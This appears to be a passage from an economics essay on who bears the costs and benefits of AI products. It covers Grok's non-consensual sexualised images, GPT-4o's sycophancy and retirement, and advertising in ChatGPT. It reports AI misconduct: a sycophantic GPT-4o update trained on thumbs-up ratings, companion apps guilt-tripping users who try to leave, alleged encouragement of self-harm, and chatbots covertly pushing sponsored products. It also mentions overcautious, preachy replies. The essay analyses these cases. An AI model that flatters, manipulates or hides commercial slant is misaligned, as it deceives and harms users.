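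A charge makes a buyer pay for the harm he does only if it depends on that harm. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Here the tax would be $500 for each woman undressed and nothing for a brighter sunset, and none of the men would pay it. A subscription costs the same for either use, no matter how many pictures the buyer makes. The company sets the price to suit its business and keeps the money. It also has a small reason to leave the feature alone, because blocking the pictures in the example would cost it $400 a month.

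A paywall may also reduce abuse because payment details make subscribers easier to trace. But that deters them only if they expect X or the police to take action against them.

### Bargaining with two million strangers

Economists sometimes reply that the people affected by an externality can settle it between themselves. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If an extra steer earns the rancher less than it costs the farmer, the rancher will give it up whether or not the law makes him pay for the damage. He would lose money by keeping it if he had to pay, and the farmer would pay him to get rid of it if he didn't. This result requires clear rights and bargaining that costs nothing. Coase knew that real bargaining costs money and thought that these costs should guide the choice of legal rules.

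In the example, a man values the picture at $20 and the woman would want $500 to allow it. If she has the right to refuse, he won't pay her price, so he doesn't make the picture. If he has the right to make it, she can pay him $50 not to. Coase's argument predicts no picture in either case, although she is $50 poorer in the second. The prediction assumes that she has the money, so it fails for a schoolgirl who has only $10 to spare and can't match the $20 the picture is worth to him, however much it would hurt her.

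Transaction costs make even this bad bargain impossible. The woman usually learns about the picture after it exists, often from an anonymous account. Paying one man to stop would not bind the next, and it might encourage others to threaten her. The lower estimate is that Grok's account posted 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, at a rate of more than 8,000 an hour. Negotiating over each one for ten minutes would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

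Dealing with the company would be simpler for everyone. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Here that was xAI, which could change one rule for all users at once, as it did in mid-January. But xAI had little reason to spend money preventing harm to people who weren't paying it. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

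### Making the company liable

If a court made xAI pay each woman for her loss, the harm would become a cost to the company, and at $500 a picture the company would block the feature without a regulator having to step in. Unlike a ban, these payments would not require the government to know in advance which safeguards work.

Damages work only if victims sue and win, and many will never sue. If the harm is *H* and the chance that a victim sues successfully is *p*, damages of *H* cost the company *pH* on average. In the example, the company earns $8 from each man who makes a picture, so with damages of $500 it gains by blocking him only if *p* is above 1.6 per cent. If one woman in a hundred sues and wins, the expected cost is $5 a picture, and the company makes more money by allowing the pictures. For the average payment to equal the harm, the court would have to award *H*/*p*, which is $50,000.

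Victims have started to test this remedy. Vergnolle points to a complaint alleging that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and to an accusation that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. A court may take years to rule on these claims. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but it is less clear that it protects a company whose own model makes the picture.

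Damages also leave the company free to do harm if it is willing to pay. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three kinds of rule in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a liability rule, someone may take what is yours if they pay a price set by a court. Under a property rule, they need your agreement first. Under a rule of inalienability, you cannot sell it even if you want to. The EU ban resembles a property rule for adults, whose consent makes an intimate picture lawful, and a rule of inalienability for sexual abuse material of children, to which nobody can consent. This fits the common view that the harm is a violation to prevent, even if a court might later award compensation.

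### Advertisers, app stores and reputation

Advertisers can make a company care about outsiders, because they don't want their brands to appear beside abuse. Many left X in 2022 and 2023. In August 2024, X sued their trade body and several large advertisers, and within days the trade body closed its brand-safety initiative. The lawsuit warned companies that might have left in 2026 that they could be sued too. Conger and colleagues describe protests from victims and investigations by governments, but no withdrawal of advertising.

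On 9 January, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available. The stores take a cut of many subscriptions sold through apps, so they may also profit from a paywall. In December the Commission asked both stores what they were doing about nudification apps, and sent similar questions to Google Search and Meta. App stores are often the main way people reach these tools, but the stores have no control over websites. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained accessible in the EU after the ban began.

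Bad publicity did not visibly reduce X's traffic. On 6 January, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the pictures, and the American capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January must account for some of the traffic. Reputational pressure also depends on someone measuring the harm. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Center published its Grok estimate.

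### What moved the company

The paywall came eight days after the surge began, when victims were protesting and several governments were asking questions. The ban on revealing pictures of real people followed within days of Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok and Britain opening its investigation. The timing alone doesn't show how much the law contributed and how much the outcry did, and a regulator has an interest in claiming credit. Still, Ofcom says xAI restricted the standalone service after the two had been in contact, even though Ofcom had no power to investigate images made there.

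The clearest sign that the law mattered is a later change covering pornography in general. SpaceXAI stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images with Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. A company worried about its reputation or advertisers would have had little reason to limit these restrictions to Britain.

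Even so, the safeguards remained unreliable. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still generating sexualised images when users said outright that the people shown had not consented.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

Sales also leave out benefits to third parties. Suppose a volunteer pays $20 a month for a coding assistant and uses it to fix a fault in a free software library. If the fix saves 10,000 firms $5 each, they gain $50,000 in total, while the AI company takes in $20. A company that follows revenue will tend to build too few products like this and too many harmful ones. The two errors don't cancel out, because the firms' savings don't help a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

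Research is the best-documented case, because other people can use a result without using it up. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimates that research and development by American companies returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. The estimate accounts for the business an innovator takes from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not society.

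One example from AI is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The company released its code in 2021, and by the following year it and a European laboratory had put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. A biologist who uses one to study malaria pays nothing, and patients who benefit from her work may never hear of AlphaFold.

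A company can try to collect more of that value, but then fewer people may benefit. When DeepMind and its sister drug-development company, Isomorphic Labs, announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code and offered a website with daily limits and a ban on commercial use. After scientists protested that they couldn't check the work or build on it, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use.

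## GPT-4o and demand that users may not endorse

The women in Grok's pictures had no say in the matter, but people chose to use GPT-4o, for a long time the default model in ChatGPT, and some of them loved it. Their choices are evidence that the model did them good, but that evidence is weaker if they would not endorse those choices on reflection.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. It later removed the whole model, but restored it within days because users protested. It retired the model in February 2026, despite renewed protests from some of them.

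### An update that users liked

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that reduce accuracy or harm the user's interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

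The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

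Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about his plan to put his savings into a candle shop, and it calls the plan brilliant. He may well press thumbs-up. That rating records how he feels when he reads the answer, and he won't go back to change it if the shop fails a year later.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, although none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval despite the testers' unease. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the decision to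 launch it wrong.

Mark Zuckerberg's rule that users are right nine times out of ten would have led to the same mistake. But some users did recognise the flattery, and their feedback helped persuade OpenAI to act within a weekend. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may like each compliment and still dislike a model that compliments everything. OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the testers preferred the update.

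### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records that by noon in California the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told protesters on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and that by 12 August it was available to all paying users.

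People missed the old models for different reasons. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a former subscriber who had used one model for creative work, another for logic and a third for writing, and was angry to lose them overnight. Another user compared the loss of GPT-4o to a death. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a different user, who said the model had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life".

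Altman wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than people's attachments to earlier technology. Salon (2025) reports that he thought it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". He also worried about people who want to use it less and feel they cannot. He told Platformer that only a very small percentage of users had such relationships with a model.

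OpenAI restored GPT-4o before anyone could have determined which users were emotionally attached to it and which had simply lost a useful tool. It restored the model only for paying users, although people on the free plan could depend on it for company just as much.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, though software developers could still use it. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That understates its popularity among those who had the choice. Only subscribers had reliable access to GPT-4o, and about one user in twenty subscribed, so 0.1 per cent of all users would be about 2 per cent of subscribers. If the figure refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it means about 900,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting again, partly because they found the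 newer model cold, but this time OpenAI did not give way.

The company said that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that dropping old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. It did not say that it was protecting anyone, and a company that cared only about revenue might have given the same reasons.

### How people come to choose what they don't endorse

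Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company can misread its users even if it only wants them to be happy. The user in their model has both impulsive and reflective preferences. She carries on impulsively whenever the next item is tempting enough. Otherwise, she decides reflectively, taking into account what is likely to happen once she starts. The company sees what she does but not whether she acted on impulse or reflection.

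In a simplified version, a woman asks a chatbot a question, and the answer is worth ten minutes of her time. Each further exchange leaves her one minute worse off, because she would rather be doing something else. If *p* is the chance that she continues on impulse after each exchange, a session averages 1/(1 − *p*) exchanges.

| Chance of continuing on impulse | Average exchanges per session | Average net value to her |
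|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | +9 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | +6 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | +1 minute |
| 95% | 20 | −9 minutes |

If the company makes the chatbot more tempting and measures session length, it will see steady improvement from the first row to the third, while her gain almost disappears. In the last row, she stops opening the chatbot if she foresees how the session will go. If she doesn't, she keeps coming back and loses nine minutes each time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' full model, engagement can likewise rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

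*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. An app on each phone tracked the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists paid some participants $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps about 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit.

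Other participants received no payment for cutting down but could set themselves daily limits. They used the apps 22 minutes a day less, a reduction of 16 per cent. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such a limit, because she could put the phone down without one. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

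That estimate depends on the model, and the experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. The estimate also doesn't mean that 31 per cent of the benefit is illusory, since the use that people regret is probably worth the least to them. But the method would work for chatbots. A company could offer a random half of its users a daily limit that is hard to override and see how many of them set one.

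### What flattery and friendliness do to users

Several experiments have examined whether people are better off with the chatbot behaviour they prefer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

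The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains on ratings like these, it will get a model that is worse at helping people make up after a quarrel. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who gave no rating. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do, and some participants may have been in the right.

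In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a model tried to form a relationship with its user. They did this by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Their trials included 3,532 people, many of whom talked to a model regularly for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Over the month, people came to enjoy the conversations less but continued to show signs of wanting them. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

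The neuroscientist Kent Berridge drew this distinction between wanting and liking in his work on reward, and he and Terry Robinson used it to explain why addicts may crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Sales figures measure only wanting. Still, most people do many things every day that have no measurable effect on their health after a month, so a lack of benefit on these scales does not prove harm.

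Companion apps, which people use as friends or romantic partners, provide the clearest evidence that a product can keep people against their stated wishes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. About two in five replies tried to keep the user talking, such as by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's engagement after they said goodbye by up to fourteen times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

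These tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that plans far enough ahead has a commercial reason to avoid them. One of the six apps, Flourish, is designed for well-being and did not use them.

The longest-running evidence about ChatGPT itself comes from a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

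But the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. MIT Media Lab warns that not all the findings show cause and effect, and that they rely partly on self-reports. The experiment that paid ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks is better evidence about causation, and it found only a small effect on loneliness.

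The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea made no progress for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such a reminder gives the user's reflective side a chance to decide, without requiring the company to know how long anyone ought to stay.

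### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's definition of these signs includes attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being. The company calls the estimates preliminary because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If its method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. The method also misses some cases.

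In 507 difficult conversations of this kind, clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI selected the conversations and helped write the standards for judging the answers, and across all the mental health topics it tested, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Attachment this rare hardly affects the total value of chatbots. If 0.15 per cent of the people in the Stanford survey were attached in this way, each valued a month's access at the $500 cap, and none of this value was real, leaving it out would lower the American total by about 0.6 per cent. A problem like the one Allcott and colleagues found on social media, spread across ordinary users, could matter far more. So people who never think of themselves as attached may give more reason than those who mourned GPT-4o to doubt that demand for chatbots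 is a good guide to their benefit.

The harm to a few people may still be severe. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied this and attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch it before a rival from Google.

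In another case, Bowen Wan, a former Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a New York Times review of her chats, which found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT sometimes reassured her when it should have urged her to see a doctor. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. No court has ruled on the allegations.

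In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also sued. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that lead people to trust it, and that it may therefore reinforce dangerous beliefs. They want OpenAI to hand over profits they say it made from young users who came to harm. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. These claims are also unproven. Even if the plaintiffs win, lawsuits involve the worst cases among hundreds of millions of users, so they can't show how common such harm is.

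### The case against protecting people from what they want

A widower's children may find it sad that he talks to a chatbot every evening, but he may prefer it to television, which nobody would try to take away from him. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not restrain an adult merely for his own good, partly because nobody else knows his situation as well or cares about it as much. John Gruber writes on Daring Fireball that GPT-4o's most attached users "need help", though he had only read their posts.

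Such relationships may also do people good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and different colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube. People felt this relief repeatedly over a week. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit after a month, but both findings can be true, since repeated short-term relief need not lead to lasting improvement. Stigma probably hides some of the benefit, as it did in Ash and colleagues' survey.

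A company that overrides its users also acts as a kind of guardian to people it has never met. A court hears evidence about an adult before appointing a guardian and can later remove that guardian, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from all its users at once. Willison relates a point professor Casey Fiesler made on TikTok, that someone who already relies on a chatbot for life advice may suffer when the company suddenly takes it away, even if the company was right to want it to be more careful. A more cautious chatbot can also annoy other users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it listed "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the faults it still had to fix.

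This is a good argument against taking away something people have knowingly chosen, but a much weaker defence of training a model to flatter. OpenAI has to choose some reward signals, and users had no more say in its decision to add thumbs-up data than in its decision to reduce that data's influence. A company that declines to reward flattery isn't forbidding anyone to do anything. The case of the goodbyes is even simpler, because a user who says he is leaving has told the app what he wants, and letting him go respects his choice.

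Mill excluded children from his argument, and most people would also exclude someone with delusions. Altman agrees about delusions. In his post on attachment, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, he wrote that OpenAI does not want its AI to reinforce a mentally fragile user's delusions, and that he worried more about subtler cases.

### Designing for what people endorse on reflection

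For these subtler cases, Altman plans to "treat adult users like adults", which will sometimes include pushing back to make sure they get what they really want (TechRadar, *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*). Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended a similar view in *Nudge* (2008), arguing for steering people towards choices that make them better off by their own judgment.

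The April update clearly fails this standard, because few people who ask about a business plan would say, if asked, that they want praise whether or not the plan is any good. The manipulative goodbyes fail it too. The standard is less useful for judging the campaign to keep GPT-4o, because many of the campaigners had reflected on their choice and written long posts about what the model meant to them and why they wanted it back. A designer applying the standard would have to count most of them as endorsing their choice, even if he thought they were mistaken. He could still insist that the model never pretend to love them, since an endorsement based on a false belief is worth less.

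In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden denies that each of us contains a rational self whose true preferences appear once we strip away impulse and error. A woman who chats with a bot for an hour every night may tell a researcher that she ought to be reading novels. She may really want to read more, or she may be giving the answer she thinks an educated person should give. If the company shortens her conversations because of that answer, it favors the mood she was in when she gave it over the mood she is in when she chats.

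The daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment avoid much of this difficulty. If a user sets a limit of thirty minutes, the company can respect that choice without deciding which of her selves is the real one, and if she never sets a limit, it can leave her alone. This only works if the limit is easy to find and hard to dismiss in a weak moment. A company that charges by the month gives up little revenue by designing it that way.

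AI companies' own rules lean towards the middle position. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is a better measure than minutes, but the chatbot in the third row of the table would still get the top score, because its user may come back every day for almost no benefit.

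The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. OpenAI says it updated the document in 2025 to make explicit that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance on it. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude may give emotional support but should also help the person find other sources of it. The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

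A written rule does little unless the company tests whether its models follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, but OpenAI had not tested the update for it. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over such behaviour even when users in an A/B test like the model. According to The New Republic, Anthropic has told prospective investors that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood".

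Both companies still need a way to find out what people endorse. After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which presumably means asking people later or watching whether they stay. This should work for the man with the candle shop, because after a year he will know whether the advice was good. It may not work for someone who asked about a quarrel with his brother. If the chatbot persuaded him that he was right and he never apologised, he may be just as satisfied with its advice a year later.

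## Advertising in ChatGPT and quality that users cannot check

A man who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother may never learn whether the advice was good. He would have more reason to question it if another company had a commercial interest in the conversation. Since February 2026, businesses have been able to buy advertising in many people's ChatGPT conversations, so a conversation can now have a paying customer other than the user.

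### Who sees the ads and what OpenAI promised

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" and said that combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling" to him. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* describes OpenAI's change of position. The change was well under way by April 2025, when leaked documents projected revenue from free users of $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026.

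ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the free plan and on ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. During the test, OpenAI did not show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

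At first the ads appeared only below ChatGPT's answers. By November some users who asked for a picture saw an ad under the words "Here's an ad while we create your image". Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* reports one user's complaint that he was shown a pet food ad, although his conversation had nothing to do with pets.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes OpenAI's method of choosing among advertisers as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual design, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a meal-kit company bids $4 a click with a score of 0.5, and a grocer bids $3 with a score of 0.9, the grocer wins by 2.7 to 2. It pays only what it needed to beat the other bid, about $2.22 a click. Both bids fall within the $3 to $5 a click that OpenAI recommends as a starting maximum, according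 to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see or buy users' conversations. OpenAI uses the current conversation and, depending on the user's settings, past chats to choose ads. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks.

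ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch, though an outside analyst estimated that about 60,000 were still active early that month. In August, the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue. That is roughly a fortieth of OpenAI's total revenue and less than a dollar a year per weekly user.

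Advertisers provide little of OpenAI's revenue so far, but they and users want different things. Suppose a woman asks which mattress to buy because she wakes up hot. If the best answer is to keep her mattress and turn the heating down, she saves several hundred dollars and no mattress company gains anything. A subscription business has a reason to tell her so, because she might renew. A business that also earns $4 when she clicks on a mattress ad has a reason to prefer a different answer, and OpenAI has promised not to act on that reason.

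### Why Anthropic refuses ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that Claude will carry no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence its answers. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

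Anthropic objects even to ads that stay separate from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app, and the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also says that developers still have a poor understanding of how the goals they give a model turn into behaviour, so a commercial goal could have unintended effects. It expects the boundary between ads and answers to blur over time, as it has in older products that came to depend on advertising.

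OpenAI has replies to some of this. Its advertising principles repeat its rule against optimising for time spent, and its exclusion of health topics might well cover the sleepless user. But several developments give some support to the prediction about boundaries, though none of them breaks the promise about answers. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes how the ads went from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to a format with no box and a label to the side. Businesses can also publish an agent, a separately labelled chat that speaks for the brand. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that users can reach the same agent through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations or through a paid ad. OpenAI has also not ruled out ads in dots, its assistant that recommends things unprompted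 and can buy them.

The pledge probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has tradeoffs and says it will explain its reasons if it has to revisit the policy.

OpenAI reports that ads have not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismiss the ads. These measures depend on what users notice, and users cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise they care about most, that ads do not influence answers.

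### Lemons and credence goods

George Akerlof explained what hidden quality can do to a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He wrote about used cars, whose owners know their faults and whose buyers don't. The same reasoning applies to three imaginary chatbots that check whether a patient's medicines are safe to take together:

| Chatbot | Monthly cost per user | Monthly value to the user |
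|---|---|---|
| Careful | $12 | $15 |
| Average | $7 | $9 |
| Careless | $2 | $3 |

Each is worth more than it costs, so all three should find buyers. But patients can't tell them apart. If the three are equally common, a patient will pay at most the average value of $9. The careful company loses money at that price and leaves. Patients realize this and expect an average value of $6, so the second company leaves too. Only the careless chatbot stays on the market, at a price of $3 or less, and $5 of the $6 in possible gains is lost.

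The real market for AI has not collapsed like this, because buyers can judge much of what they get. A programmer, for example, soon finds out if a model writes bad code. The narrower danger is that a company competing for customers has reason to spend money on the qualities of a chatbot that they can see and skimp on the rest.

Economists had already distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before buying from those she discovers by use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which she cannot judge even after use without great expense. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. The problem is worst when the same person diagnoses the need and sells the remedy.

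Professional training does not solve this problem. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28 per cent of them recommended a filling.

A chatbot's answers contain qualities of every kind:

| Quality | When the user can judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and tone | At once | She can see that the answer is clear and polite |
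| A wrong fact | After use | The museum is shut when she arrives |
| A missed diagnosis | Late or never | Her symptoms pass, and the illness returns years later |
| A slanted recommendation | Never, from her own answers | The hotel is pleasant, but another would have suited her better |

The last row differs from the others because slant is a pattern across many answers. She can't tell from one good hotel whether the model favours hotels that pay. Someone would have to ask the same question thousands of times, with and without a sponsor, and compare the results.

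### Whether people notice a slanted answer

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored any promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

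Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. The detection score below is the share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
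| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, and the labels did not significantly reduce it. The models were most successful in conversations where they added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, which is hard for a user to recognise as advertising.

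The harm to these readers is less clear. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. The books may have been fine, since sponsorship was assigned at random and the chatbot chose from titles that matched the request. But satisfaction is weak evidence about a credence quality, because the readers never saw the book an impartial adviser would have picked. For a loan or a medicine, the difference between the sponsored choice and the impartial one could be large.

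OpenAI has promised not to do what the last three groups experienced. Its ads are more like those in the second row, but they are further from the answer.

Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), users often failed to recognise the ads and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them. If a company compared disclosed and undisclosed ads in user tests, the way OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o, it could conclude that hiding the ads improves the product.

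### When the operator's interest conflicts with the user's

Salvi and colleagues ordered their models to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the operator, the business that runs the chatbot, only suggests favouring a sponsor. They asked 23 models to help people book flights and to prioritise certain airlines that paid the operator a commission. In the main test, a model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. They ran each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer 100 times.

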